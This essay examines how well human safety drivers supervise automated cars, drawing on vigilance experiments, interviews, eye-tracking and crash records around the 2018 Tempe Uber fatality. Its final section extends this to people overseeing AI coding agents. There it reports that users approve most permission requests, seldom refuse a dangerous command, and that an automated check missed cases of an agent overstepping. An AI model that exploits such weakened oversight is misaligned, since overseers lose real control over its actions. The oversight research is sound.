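The most useful rule would combine a short application with inspections and require companies to tell the regulator before removing a promised safeguard. Uber would then have had to explain beforehand its move from two people in each car to one. Officials might still have accepted the explanation, since no test car had yet killed anyone, but they could have asked what would replace the second person's attention, and Uber had no good answer.

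## Evidence on safety drivers gathered since 2018

Most experiments on monitoring before the Tempe crash used clocks, gauges or radar screens. Since 2018, researchers have tested people in real and simulated automated cars, interviewed safety drivers, and recorded where professional operators look. Companies have also run test fleets over millions of miles in that time. Experiments can isolate a cause, but the participants are rarely professionals and are in no danger of hurting anyone if they miss something. Interviews draw on safety drivers' own experience, but the drivers may not want to admit to lapses. The fleets drive in real traffic, but the companies that run them decide much of what the public learns.

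### Missed hazards in a simulated car

Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018) tested whether people supervising an automated car become less vigilant over time, as Mackworth's subjects did when watching a clock. Their article, *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, appeared online eleven days before Herzberg's death. Participants watched the road for hazards from a simulated car for 40 minutes. As the drive went on, their detection rate fell steeply and they reacted more slowly to the hazards they did notice. They also rated the work as demanding and stressful.

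A follow-up study at Texas Tech University used nearly the same task with 60 students, whose average age was just under 20. The simulated car drove itself at 60 mph along a straight rural road in fog. Every two or four seconds it passed a vehicle stopped at an intersection, which was visible for a third of a second. About one in 19 of these vehicles stuck out 15 inches into the car's lane, and the student had to press a button on the steering wheel when one did.

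The students caught fewer dangerous vehicles in the second ten minutes than in the first, then their detection rate levelled off. They did worse when the vehicles came more often and when they couldn't predict which side of the road the next one would be on. This supports the view that watching wears people out, since bored students should have done better with more to look at. But false alarms fell too, so some students may have become more reluctant to press the button.

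We can infer little about Tempe from the size of the decline. A dangerous vehicle appeared every 37 to 75 seconds on average, far more often than a safety driver meets a real emergency, but the students had only a glimpse of each one, whereas Herzberg was in plain view for several seconds. The timing of the decline is more useful. Most of it came within 20 minutes, as in the older experiments, so even the breaks every two hours that Uber introduced after the crash come too late to prevent the decline.

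### Drivers who watched the road and still crashed

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) examined the step that follows the students' task of noticing something, when a person has to decide whether to act. The researchers tested 106 Volvo employees on a track in Sweden, excluding anyone who worked on automation or as a test driver. The cars were Volvo XC90s, the model that Uber had converted.

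Each participant's car followed another at 70 km/h (43 mph) for about half an hour while special software drove it almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved around an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, leaving the participant about three seconds before reaching it. The obstacle had also been briefly visible on a curve, when it was 14 seconds ahead.

In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 people that the car could handle the whole drive but that they should still supervise it, and banned phones. All 30 looked away from the road for more than two seconds at least once, and 11 did so for more than eight seconds. One person looked at the middle of the steering wheel for 39.6 seconds, and another was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself in this experiment, and only one participant had started to steer before it did.

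These results give some support to the NTSB's view that Vasquez's distraction was typical. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds, and at least one participant in Sweden looked away for longer, without a phone and within half an hour in the car. But the participants looked at the road for 79 percent of the drive on average, whereas Vasquez spent 34 percent of hers looking down at the console, not counting any other looks away from the road. She was less attentive than most of them, even though her job was to watch the road and they had heard that the car could manage by itself.

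In the other two experiments, the car did not brake for the obstacle. Participants received better instructions and got reminders when they looked away for too long.

| Participants | Preparation | Reminders | Hit the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | Two-page manual | To look at the road | 5 |
| 30 | Half-hour class on the system's limits | To look at the road | 7 |
| 30 | The same class | To look at the road and hold the wheel | 9 |

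In total, 21 of 76 people (28 percent) hit the obstacle. With so few participants, the true figure for people like them could be from about 19 to 39 percent. The differences between the groups were not statistically significant, so holding the wheel probably didn't make crashes more likely, but it didn't visibly prevent them either. Seven of the nine people in the last group who crashed had their hands on the wheel.

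In the 16-person group, all five who crashed were looking at the road ahead throughout the last five seconds. Most of the people who crashed said afterwards that they had trusted the car, or had realised too late that it wasn't going to do anything. They rated their trust at 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for the people who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the crash, so they may have overstated their trust to excuse themselves.

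Of the 60 people who took the class, 16 crashed. Six of those 16 looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with three of the 44 who didn't crash, so the paper's subtitle, which refers to drivers with their eyes on the threat, isn't quite right for this group. Looking at the road evidently helped, but the other ten crashed without looking away in those five seconds.

The setting probably made people slower to act than they would be in traffic, because two researchers sat in the car, the road was otherwise empty, and hitting a rubbish bag is less serious than hitting a pedestrian. Two of the five who crashed in the second experiment had chosen not to intervene. Victor and colleagues accept that they can't say how often this would happen on a real road.

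Their experiments matter for Tempe because of what they imply about the remedies, though they don't explain why Vasquez failed, since she wasn't looking. The NTSB's calculation assumed that an attentive driver would brake on seeing Herzberg. If Vasquez's car had sounded a reminder after 3.4 seconds, as Volvo's did in the class experiments, it would have gone off about 2.6 seconds before the impact. Allowing for the braking she needed to do, she would have had about 1.7 seconds to look up, see a woman with a bicycle, realise that the car was not going to stop, and hit the pedal. Some of Volvo's participants failed at the third of these steps.

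The simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports similar results with more realistic hazards, including pedestrians near the road, by day and after dark. Using the automation did not consistently change how soon drivers first looked at a hazard, but they steered or braked significantly later than when driving manually and came closer to a collision. Most manual drivers acted before the hazard had fully developed, whereas drivers using the automation more often waited to see what would happen.

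DeGuzman (2019) trained 16 people to recognise situations in which a simulated car's automation would predictably fail, then compared their responses to these failures and to ones that came without warning. When a failure was predictable, people changed where they looked, put their hands on the wheel sooner and took over sooner. Uber's safety drivers could have learned to expect trouble near people crossing away from a crosswalk, but they could not have seen the software's labels for Herzberg changing.

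### What safety drivers say about their own attention

Interviews with professionals have produced more favourable evidence. Chu and colleagues interviewed their 26 Chinese safety drivers between March and July 2022. Twenty-four said that supervising the car took much more attention than driving it themselves. Few had noticed their attention fading on a long drive, and some thought it improved.

Professionals might do better than the people in the experiments for several reasons. The interviewees had driven for a living for 6.8 years on average. They usually worked for no more than an hour at a time, on busy city streets that gave them plenty to look at. They also risked injury if they missed something. One said that about half of his training group had failed the company's exams, so the people who reached the road had been screened.

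They also knew that their cars made mistakes, whereas most of the Volvo participants had seen none before the obstacle. This knowledge may be less of an advantage than it seems, because seeing an obvious mistake did not make everyone in Volvo's second experiment wary. Halfway through, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 people did not steer it back. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

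The interviewees also had reasons to present themselves well. Eight said their companies would punish or even dismiss them over accidents, and Chu and colleagues acknowledge that people may have been unwilling to admit neglect. Private owners, who can admit inattention without risking a job, are more candid. In *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, a user of Tesla's assistance system describes getting absorbed in music or a phone call and forgetting to nudge the wheel, until the car beeped and switched the system off.

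Even an honest safety driver may not know how attentive they are. Adam Caplinger, the Uber driver who reported his own phone use, did not remember some of it. The interviews are therefore weak evidence that professionals stay alert, but good evidence that the work is tiring. One interviewee said he was exhausted by the end of the day, and the simulator participants also found the task demanding.

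The interviews are more informative about takeovers, because employers gave different instructions. Some told drivers to hold back so engineers could see what the car would do, while others told them to take over as soon as something felt wrong. Most drivers followed these instructions in ordinary situations, but they said that in an emergency they ignored them and acted on instinct. Twenty-one of the 26 drivers would rather take control in a risky situation even if the car's decision might be right.

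If safety drivers really behave this way, Uber's rule against emergency takeovers unless a collision was imminent may have done the most harm in the seconds before a situation became frightening. A driver who is still unsure can follow the rule and wait, and by the time the driver takes over on instinct, there may be too little time left to avoid a collision.

Safety drivers also have to adjust their trust in the car when its software changes. The interviewees said it took months of watching the car to learn what it could do, and one needed about a year. Each update could make some of that knowledge out of date, and engineers usually gave them only a rough idea of what had changed. One interviewee described a new version with so many strange faults that the drivers felt unsafe.

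Companies varied in how they assigned blame, and two-thirds of the interviewees considered their own company's system unfair. Chinese law held the safety driver responsible even for traffic violations caused by the automation. One man said his company compensated him for such fines but could not restore the points he lost on his licence. Another feared being blamed whatever he did, because taking over could make him part of the cause and not taking over would mean he had failed at his job.

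### Where professional operators look

*Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of all eight people who supervised a small fleet of automated shuttle buses in Linköping, Sweden. The researchers recorded the operators' eyes to check what they said about their attention. The operators were experienced bus drivers with four days of special training. The shuttles ran at about 13 km/h (8 mph) on a 3.7-kilometre route through a university campus and a suburb.

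In May 2021 the operators wore eye-tracking glasses during the first and last hours of an afternoon shift. The researchers compared each glance with a framework that sets out where a driver needs to look in a given situation. The operators omitted 21 percent of the necessary looks to the left, 38 percent of those to the right and 58 percent of those to the rear.

Other vehicles often run into the back of cautious automated ones, as they did with Uber's test cars. Some of Chu's interviewees said they had to watch the road behind them for this reason.

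This is close to the evidence that Parasuraman and Manzey's definition of complacency requires. But the researchers did not record the same people driving the route manually, so we don't know how much the automation contributed. Bus drivers may skip some of these glances when driving manually too. The percentages are also rough, because they come from eight people at one site. And an operator who misses something at 8 mph usually has more time to correct the mistake than Vasquez had at 44 mph.

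Tiredness doesn't seem to explain the missing glances. In a second study, the operators wore sleep trackers for two months in 2023. They slept for less than six hours before 27 percent of their shifts, but rated themselves as sleepy in only 1 percent. The evidence is indirect, because the two studies took place two years apart and one of the eight people had changed. But it fits the Tempe case, where the NTSB found no sign that Vasquez was tired. Making sure that safety drivers are well rested may therefore not be enough to keep them looking where they should.

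The outsourcing company TaskUs also interviewed people who work with automated vehicles. *Inside AV safety* reports that long waits made it hard for them to stay alert, and sudden emergencies then caused spikes of stress. But these workers mainly go out to vehicles that need help, so their waits are only roughly comparable to a safety driver's shift.

### Waymo's sleeping driver

Three months after Herzberg's death, a Waymo minivan with a safety driver crashed on a freeway in Mountain View, California. Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Self-Driving Car Crashed After Driver Dozed Off Back In June*, citing a report by The Information, says the driver seemed to doze off after about an hour on the road. The driver's foot then pressed the accelerator, which switched off the automation. According to TaxiPoint (2018), a bell signalled the change to manual driving and a second alert followed, but neither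 woke the driver. The minivan hit the median, damaging a tyre and its bumper, but nobody was hurt.

Leftlane News' *Waymo driver falls asleep, crashes car* (2018) called the crash entirely the human's fault because the automation had not failed. That is a narrow way to judge a test car, since Waymo used the driver as a safeguard and its design allowed the driver to switch off the automation while asleep. The crash also happened in manual mode, so a count of crashes under computer control would leave it out, even though monotonous supervision may well have caused it.

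Waymo responded by putting two people in its cars for all night-time tests. Uber also went back to two-person crews after Tempe, so both companies evidently came to think that two people were safer in at least some conditions. Their opinion is informed, but neither company published a comparison of one-person and two-person crews, and the evidence on second operators is still limited.

In the Volvo experiments, the participant who fell asleep did so with two other people in the car, who asked for a sleepiness rating about every six minutes but otherwise kept quiet. A silent companion may not keep a driver awake, so a company that pays for a second person should probably also give the pair a reason to talk. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) describes a test-track trial of a cheaper substitute, a conversational AI system meant to counter the fatigue of having nothing to do. Such a system might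 keep a driver awake, but it would not watch the road as a second person could.

By 2020 Waymo had a fatigue programme for its safety drivers, which it mentions in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020). It published a fuller proposal, *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (2022), that covers preventing fatigue, detecting it and dealing with it. CleanTechnica's *Waymo Explains How It Keeps Test Drivers Attentive & Safe From Fatigue* (2022) describes five parts:

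- continuing education about fatigue and how to avoid it;
- regular surveys in which safety drivers report how tired they are, and which supervisors are not supposed to use to judge performance;
- a camera system that can sound a tone, vibrate the seat, flash a light and send live video to a person elsewhere;
- short tasks during monotonous driving, such as answering a question by pressing a button on the steering wheel;
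- schedules with enough breaks, and other work for people who are too tired to drive.

The framework also includes a second alert for when a car switches to manual driving, in case the driver took over by accident. The driver in Mountain View did this, but an alarm failed to wake them, so this alert might fail too.

The main difference from Uber's arrangements in early 2018 is that somebody would notice a lapse while it was happening. Vasquez wasn't tired, so the surveys and schedules would have done little for her, but live video might have stopped her on her first lap.

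Waymo doesn't rely on cameras alone. Francesca Favaro, who led its work on safety research and best practices, told Axios in *Smart cars' biggest safety risk?* (2022) that cameras can help but are not the whole solution. Drawing on more than ten years of road tests, the company decided that it also needed to give drivers something to do. Waymo has more relevant experience than any laboratory, but the published accounts show only which measures a careful employer thinks are necessary, not how many lapses those measures prevented.

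### When the takeover causes the crash

An alert safety driver can also cause a crash by taking control. In October 2018 a Waymo car was travelling at 21 mph in the middle lane of three in Mountain View when a car on its left began to move over, according to Government Technology's *In Waymo Self Driving Car Crash Human Driver Was at Fault*. The safety driver took control and steered right. He had not seen a motorcyclist passing on that side, and the car's rear bumper hit the motorcycle, injuring the rider.

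*The very human challenge of safe driving* (Waymo, 2018) reports a simulation in which the automation, left in control, slowed down, moved over slightly within its lane and avoided both vehicles. This deserves some caution because Waymo was judging its own product. It is plausible, though, because the car was tracking vehicles in every direction at once while the driver was concentrating on the one to his left.

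This safety driver behaved as most of Chu's interviewees said they would, trusting himself over the car when he sensed danger. The Volvo participants who crashed made the opposite mistake and trusted the car for too long. More vigilance would not necessarily prevent both mistakes, because the driver must also judge, in a second or two, whether he or the car will handle the situation better. A company that tells its drivers to take over early will have fewer crashes like Tempe's and probably more like this one. That is usually the better outcome, since braking or swerving too soon rarely kills anyone.

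In other crashes, a safety driver may be able to do little. *Behind the scenes of Waymo's worst automated truck crash* describes one in which another truck moved into a Waymo truck's lane, forced it off the road and did not stop. The driver aboard the Waymo truck went to hospital with injuries the company called moderate.

### Crash reports without miles

Nobody can calculate from public records how often cars with a safety driver crash per million miles, or compare that rate with the rate for cars without one. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, explains why in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. Federal rules require companies to report crashes, but not how far their cars drive or how many of those miles they drive with a person at the wheel. Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage, but other companies don't.

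The crash reports record whether a human operator was present. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one from June 2026, in which a Waymo car going straight on a freeway collided with a passenger car. The report lists a minor injury, and the Waymo was towed. It also lists an operator inside the car, but doesn't show whether that person was watching the road, tried to take over or had time to.

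Waymo reported in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) that it had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads by late 2020, most of them with a trained person in the driver's seat. It could not have driven that far if its safety drivers had routinely missed serious errors. But the total covers eleven years of changing software and doesn't show how often a driver had to prevent a crash. A fleet's low crash count could therefore be due to attentive drivers or to software that seldom needs them.

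Tesla's robotaxis are even harder to assess. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it put an employee in the front passenger seat to monitor the car. Uber's event tagger used to sit in the same seat, which has a good view of the road but no steering wheel or brake pedal. The arrangement therefore relies on the monitor's attention but limits their ability to intervene. Outsiders don't have mileage figures that separate monitored trips from the rest, so they can't calculate crash rates, and it is too early to say whether the monitors make the service safer.

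### Whether cameras restore attention or only gaze

Uber, Waymo and many carmakers now use cameras to check on drivers, so it matters how well the cameras work. The Volvo experiments are the best evidence that reminders change where people look. Between 10 and 15 seconds before the obstacle, people who got reminders were looking at the road 93 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for people who didn't. In the second experiment, nobody looked away for more than eight seconds.

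In the second experiment by Victor and colleagues, a researcher in the back seat, rather than camera software, watched video of the driver's face and triggered the warnings. A real system will make mistakes that an observer would not. The team changed the instructions and the reminders at the same time, so the improvement may be partly due to people knowing more about their job.

The 28 percent who crashed show that making people look at the road is not enough to prevent crashes, but they don't show that it is useless. The car braked by itself in the first experiment, so nobody measured how many people would have crashed without reminders, and that figure might have been far higher. The people who crashed after the class were more likely to have glanced away at the end, which suggests that better monitoring would have prevented some of these crashes.

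Cameras may also misread professional drivers. Goncalves reports in *Different Drivers, Different Signals* that the eye movements associated with distraction and fatigue differ between ordinary drivers and those with emergency-response training. Developers mostly set up commercial systems using data from the general public. Safety drivers are trained differently from emergency responders, so the finding may not apply to them, but a company should test its cameras on its own staff before relying on the alarms.

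Waymo's button-pressing tasks go further, since a person who responds is at least awake. But someone can answer a question about the weather without having noticed a pedestrian. The tasks might also do harm, because people in Parasuraman's simulator neglected the automation when they had other tasks, and the Texas Tech students did worse as their workload rose. Those people were busy all the time, though, and Waymo adds its tasks when little is happening. Nobody has published a direct test of whether adding tasks at those times helps safety drivers catch the car's mistakes.

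The experiments, the eye-tracking study and Waymo's practice all suggest that an employer can't assume people will keep watching the road because they were told to. Only the interviews suggest otherwise, and they are the evidence most likely to be distorted by people's wish to look good. Cameras can probably get drivers to look back at the road, which restores some attention, because a driver who isn't looking has almost no chance of seeing a hazard. Vasquez wasn't looking, and a camera that did more than record would have addressed that. But cameras don't correct a mistaken belief about what the car is about to do, so some drivers would still see a hazard and wait for the car to respond.

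### Cars with nobody to watch them

Waymo eventually removed the safety driver from its passenger service. Fortune reported in November 2026 that the company had analysed more than 270 million driverless miles, up to June of that year. That is more than 13 times the distance Waymo had driven by late 2020, mostly with a safety driver. Waymo found that its cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers.

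This difference is strong evidence that a mature system can drive safely without a person in the driver's seat. The analysis is Waymo's own, and IIHS warns that the public crash databases make comparisons with human drivers difficult, but counting problems alone are unlikely to explain a difference this large.

Waymo compared its cars with ordinary drivers, not with test cars that have a person aboard, so the comparison doesn't show that safety drivers are useless or that Uber's car would have been safer without one. Waymo also sends cars out without a safety driver only where it has decided that the software is ready, and uses safety drivers for much of the earlier work. Supervised cars could therefore have more crashes per mile simply because their work is harder. Although Vasquez proved to be poor protection against errors in Uber's software, removing her would have left the car with none.

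Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, about the staff who remotely assist their driverless cars. In the resulting report, his office found that the industry still depends on these staff in difficult situations. But Waymo wrote in 2020 that its remote assistants could not drive the car. They can help a car that is stuck or cannot interpret its surroundings, and nobody expects them to brake for a pedestrian with only a second to react.

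That leaves the braking to the car. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to Waymo, the car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before the impact, faster than a person could have. That would have removed nearly nine-tenths of the car's kinetic energy. Uber's car slowed only from 43 mph to 39 mph after it detected the emergency.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of Waymo crashes in the newsletter Understanding AI, describes the Santa Monica crash as the only one it examined in which a moving Waymo hit someone or something and might share the blame. The car was traveling below the 25 mph limit, but it was school drop-off time and a 15 mph school zone began 40 feet away, so a careful human driver might already have been going slower.

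## When a person can usefully watch a nearly reliable system

Before a developer can send out cars with nobody in the driver's seat, it has to test software that still makes dangerous mistakes, though less and less often. A safety driver's usefulness during testing depends on how often the car makes these mistakes and how often the driver misses them.

### Failures times misses

Call a failure dangerous if it will cause a crash unless someone steps in. If a car has f dangerous failures per mile and its safety driver misses a share m of them, then

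harm per mile = f × m

The formula counts crashes but not their severity. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, include the same product in the total failure rate of a test car and its human supervisor. They argue that people supervise less well as failures become rarer, so safe testing can become harder as the software improves. This table uses made-up figures to show how that could happen.

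| Stage of development | Dangerous failures | Share the driver misses | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early software, alert driver | 1 in 1,000 miles | 1% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Better software, equally alert driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 miles |
| Better software, break-even | 1 in 10,000 miles | 10% | 1 in 100,000 miles |
| Better software, relaxed driver | 1 in 10,000 miles | 20% | 1 in 50,000 miles |

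With the relaxed driver, the software is ten times better and the tests are twice as dangerous. An improvement makes testing safer only if misses grow by a smaller factor than failures shrink:

m₂ / m₁ < f₁ / f₂

A driver's growing inattention can offset only so much of the car's improvement, because nobody can miss more than 100 percent of failures. Once the car in this example fails less than once per 100,000 miles, it is safer with no driver than it was at the start with an alert one. The company's problem comes before that point, when the car is reliable enough for the driver to relax but not reliable enough to run without one.

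The 20 percent figure is the most open to doubt. The NTSB wrote that people detect failures less well when a system seldom fails. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, describes the same pattern in baggage screening and in mammography, where only three to five screenings in 1,000 show a cancer. But *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* found no such pattern. In that 2019 experiment, 96 people watched automated displays that were 70, 85 and 95 percent reliable, and they caught failures about equally well at every level. However, each person divided attention fairly evenly among all the displays, and even the best display was wrong one time in 20, so the result is weak evidence about someone watching a single, very reliable machine.

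If misses don't rise as the software improves, testing becomes safer in direct proportion to the improvement. A company can measure m to find out which case applies. It could stage failures and count how many its safety drivers correct. Airports similarly add pictures of fake weapons to the X-ray images that screeners check, which Cymek describes as a way to improve detection of real ones. If drivers corrected 30 staged failures in a row, the company could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than about 10 percent. Showing that they miss fewer than 1 percent would take about 300 corrections in a row. Drivers who know a test is coming will be unusually alert, so the company would have to hide harmless failures in ordinary shifts to get a realistic figure.

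### What 73 laps could teach

Vasquez's 73 laps with the automation on covered about 820 miles. The most favourable assumption for the car is that she encountered no dangerous failure on any of those laps, though the public record doesn't establish this.

If the chance of a dangerous failure is p per lap, the chance of n laps without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that to 5 percent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 73 laps, p is about 1 in 24, so she could be 95 percent confident only that the car failed dangerously no more than once every 24 laps, or about every 270 miles.

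| True rate of dangerous failures | Chance that 73 laps contain none |
|---|---|
| 1 in 24 laps | About 5% |
| 1 in 100 laps | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 laps | 93% |
| 1 in 50,000 laps | 99.9% |

A car that failed dangerously once in 100 laps on average would be appallingly unsafe, yet nearly half of drivers who had completed 73 laps, as the Tempe safety driver had, would never have seen such a failure. Seventy-three laps without one feel like a lot of evidence because they take months to complete, but they provide almost no information about how the car handles rare emergencies.

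The calculation also treats every lap as an equal test, which overstates how much the laps tested the software. In June 2018 the city counted 66 pedestrians and 12 cyclists in 24 hours along about 500 feet of North Mill Avenue around the crash site, and the NTSB thought a nearby musical event had raised the number. A car at 44 mph covers that distance in under eight seconds, so on most laps nobody would have been there for the software to misjudge.

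Looking away leaves a driver with even weaker evidence of the car's reliability. After looking down for a long time, Vasquez could not have known whether the software had handled something difficult or the road had been empty. A driver who isn't watching also can't notice near misses, so the car will seem more reliable to her than to a colleague who watches closely.

Uber had far more data than the safety driver. Its fleet had driven the loop about 50,000 times, or 560,000 miles, nearly 700 times her experience. If none of those laps had included a dangerous failure, the rule of three would have put the failure rate below about 1 in 17,000 laps. The company could also have counted how often its drivers had prevented a crash. Uber could therefore judge much better than any driver how far to trust the car, and could have told its drivers.

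Even 560,000 miles is too few to judge how often a test fleet kills people. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* that ordinary American traffic kills about one pedestrian every 500 million miles. At that rate, we would expect about a thousandth of a death from the fleet's laps of the loop. To show with 95 percent confidence that its tests were no deadlier than ordinary traffic, a company would need to drive 1.5 billion miles without killing a pedestrian. Koopman concludes that test fleets are still so small that their "budget" for deaths should be zero.

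### Two people who relax together

If one safety driver misses 20 percent of dangerous failures, adding a second person who is just as good should reduce that to 4 percent (0.2 × 0.2). Cymek gives the same arithmetic for inspectors who each find 70 percent of faults. Together, two should find 91 percent and three 97.3 percent, but only if they work completely independently.

Two people in a test car don't. They sit through the same quiet stretch of road, at the same hour, after the same run of good laps. Suppose that each misses 80 percent of failures during the dullest fifth of the shift and 5 percent the rest of the time. Each still misses 20 percent on average. But the chance that both miss the same failure is now

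0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.13

Adding the second person cuts misses from 20 percent to 13 percent, instead of to 4 percent. These figures are also made up, but in general, anything that makes both people relax at the same time takes away much of the benefit of having two.

People may also try less hard because they have a partner. In the two experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants checked an automated system alone or with a partner while doing other tasks. Partners who expected only the team's result to count each made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Together, they did no better than one person. When partners expected feedback on their own performance, they each monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pairs did better than one person.

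Cymek's later experiments were more encouraging. In each, people searched images for rare targets. About 20 worked alone and 40 worked in pairs, with one partner searching after the other. The pairs found more targets than the individuals, even when the second person could see the first one's marks and spent less time searching as a result. But a safety driver and passenger watch at the same time, which is closer to the setup in Cymek's 2018 study.

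The lesson for test cars is to check that both the driver and the passenger are watching the road. The camera system that Uber installed after the crash monitored only the person in the driver's seat, and its published description includes nothing that would have shown a supervisor whether the passenger was watching too.

### What a useful monitor needs

To prevent a crash, a safety driver has to look at the road, notice the hazard, realise that the car won't deal with it, and act in time. Someone who manages each step 95 percent of the time will manage all four only 81 percent of the time (0.95⁴), assuming the steps are independent. So a fairly good driver can fail nearly 20 percent of the time without being negligent.

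The conditions for a useful monitor follow from those steps, along with one for the occasions when the person fails anyway.

| Condition | What it helps with | In Tempe |
|---|---|---|
| Time to act | Deciding and braking | Present for a driver watching the road, absent for one waiting for the alert |
| A visible sign of trouble | Noticing, and realising the car won't respond | Partly lacking: Herzberg was visible, the software's mistake was not |
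| Practice | Deciding and braking | Partly lacking: drivers rehearsed emergencies, but seldom unexpected ones |
| A workload that holds attention | Looking and noticing | Lacking on a quiet, familiar loop |
| Checks on attention | Looking | Lacking: Uber recorded its drivers but rarely reviewed the video |
| A machine layer that does not wait for the human | Preventing or softening the crash when the person fails | Lacking: Volvo's braking was off and Uber's held back |

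Slowing the car is the easiest way to give the driver more time. An attentive driver in Tempe had less than three seconds to react after the curve. At 25 mph, the limit Uber adopted after the crash, she would have had about six, enough to hesitate for a couple of seconds and still stop.

A visible sign of trouble is harder to provide, because the worst mistakes are the ones the software doesn't detect. In the 2019 experiment with three displays, people overlooked the automation's missed detections about two and a half times as often as its false alarms, which at least give a person something to notice.

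Both too much and too little work can make a person worse at monitoring. Participants in the same experiment caught fewer failures when they were busier. But Young, who has studied driving automation and investigated railway accidents, warns in the safety magazine HindSight that people with too little to do are badly prepared for surprises. The job has to keep the driver occupied with the road itself, for instance through varied routes and spells of manual driving. Extra work on a tablet would keep her busy but take her eyes off the road.

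With an independent automatic braking system, harm becomes f × m × b, where b is the chance that the system fails to prevent the crash. A system that prevented half of the crashes would cancel the doubling in the first table, even with the relaxed driver. Boredom doesn't affect it, but darkness or an odd-looking obstacle might make it fail at the same time as the main software.

Practice and a clear view don't help a driver who isn't looking, so independent braking and checks on the driver's attention were the conditions that mattered most in Tempe.

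### Better support, more layers, proof or removal

People who accept this account can still disagree about what to do with the safety driver.

The simplest answer is to support the safety driver better. In the first table, cutting the relaxed driver's misses from 20 percent to 5 percent would reduce crashes to one per 200,000 miles without any change to the software. Koopman calls complacency "the expected outcome" of asking someone to supervise a system that mostly works, and argues that better training and selection are not enough unless the company continually monitors its drivers and acts on what it finds. But the Volvo track experiments showed that people can watch an obstacle and still wait for the car to brake.

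The NTSB preferred to count the human as one safety layer among several. The best argument for this is that a bored person and a badly programmed computer tend to fail for different reasons, so each can cover for the other. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework by researchers from several disciplines, also treats human oversight as one layer within a wider system, because it can't deal with every risk. But each layer has to be good enough to help when the others fail, because having several layers can lead people to rely on them. In Tempe, the braking design depended on a driver who was relying on the car.

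Koopman gives less weight to the automated safeguards. He accepts that Volvo's braking would have improved the odds, but says that avoiding the pedestrian was the safety driver's job because everyone expects a prototype to make mistakes. He is right about Uber's software, but he undervalues Volvo's system, which was a finished product and did not need an alert driver.

A stricter answer is to require proof, before any road test, that the car and driver are safe together. Koopman and Osyk propose a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, which would have to establish that:

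- the supervisor is alert and can respond in time;
- the supervisor handles failures adequately;
- the car fails in ways, and at a rate, that a person can realistically supervise.

The last requirement is unusual because a company would have to show that its drivers could still cope when the software failed less often, and show it again as the software changed. Companies normally treat fewer failures as good news and might respond by relaxing supervision, as Uber arguably did when it removed the second person from the car. The NTSB made a related point to the Department of Transportation in December 2018, when it wrote that road testing "cannot serve to demonstrate safety" and asked for safety to be defined before tests began.

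A company can make a safety case without waiting for data on deaths. If that data takes 1.5 billion miles to collect, a company with 40 cars will never have enough. But it can estimate f by simulating what the car would have done if its drivers hadn't taken over, and m from staged failures and video. Both estimates would be rough, though much better than anything Uber had. A company could make itself look safer by staging easy failures, so an outsider should check the estimates.

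The remaining option is to remove the person once the machine is good enough. In the simple model this never helps, because even a poor monitor catches something. But safety drivers also cause crashes, as one did in 2018 when he steered a Waymo car into a motorcyclist. If the person causes w crashes per mile, the seat is better empty when

w > f × (1 − m)

that is, when the driver causes more crashes than she prevents. Take a car with one dangerous failure per million miles and a driver who misses half of them. She prevents one crash every two million miles, so she does net harm if she causes one more often than that. Waymo's driverless record makes it plausible that a good system can reach this point. The inequality gives no excuse for getting there early, however, since a company must know f before it can use it, and it learns f largely from supervised miles.

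Koopman and Osyk have the strongest position for cars that still need testing. Better support and extra layers are ways to meet their standard, and a company can justify removing the supervisor by showing that it no longer needs one. Uber could not have met even the first requirement in March 2018.

### People who supervise AI agents

Researchers have begun to apply lessons from the Tempe crash to other kinds of AI. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (2026) cites the NTSB's finding on complacency as a warning about robots and other systems that act in the physical world. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) compares Vasquez with a nurse blamed for not catching a medical chatbot's bad advice. The closest parallel in daily use is a person supervising an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as running commands on a computer. Many agents ask the user's permission before a risky step. *Oversight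 Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that more requests can make this less safe, because a reviewer who would read five requests a day will start clicking "approve" without reading when there are 500.

Measurements support the worry. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97 percent of permission requests. This proves little by itself, since most requests are harmless and the same users reject 39 percent of the agent's plans. But the company also had 1,053 paid testers work through a session in which one request was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests, though people who click quickly may also have got through more requests. An automated check blocked 89 percent of the same commands. The testers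 caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding human review would have raised detection by about half a percentage point. Anthropic was arguing for its own automated check. The testers were also not protecting their own work, so careful users probably do better. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of the check missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped, and it advises against replacing careful human review with the check where the stakes are high.

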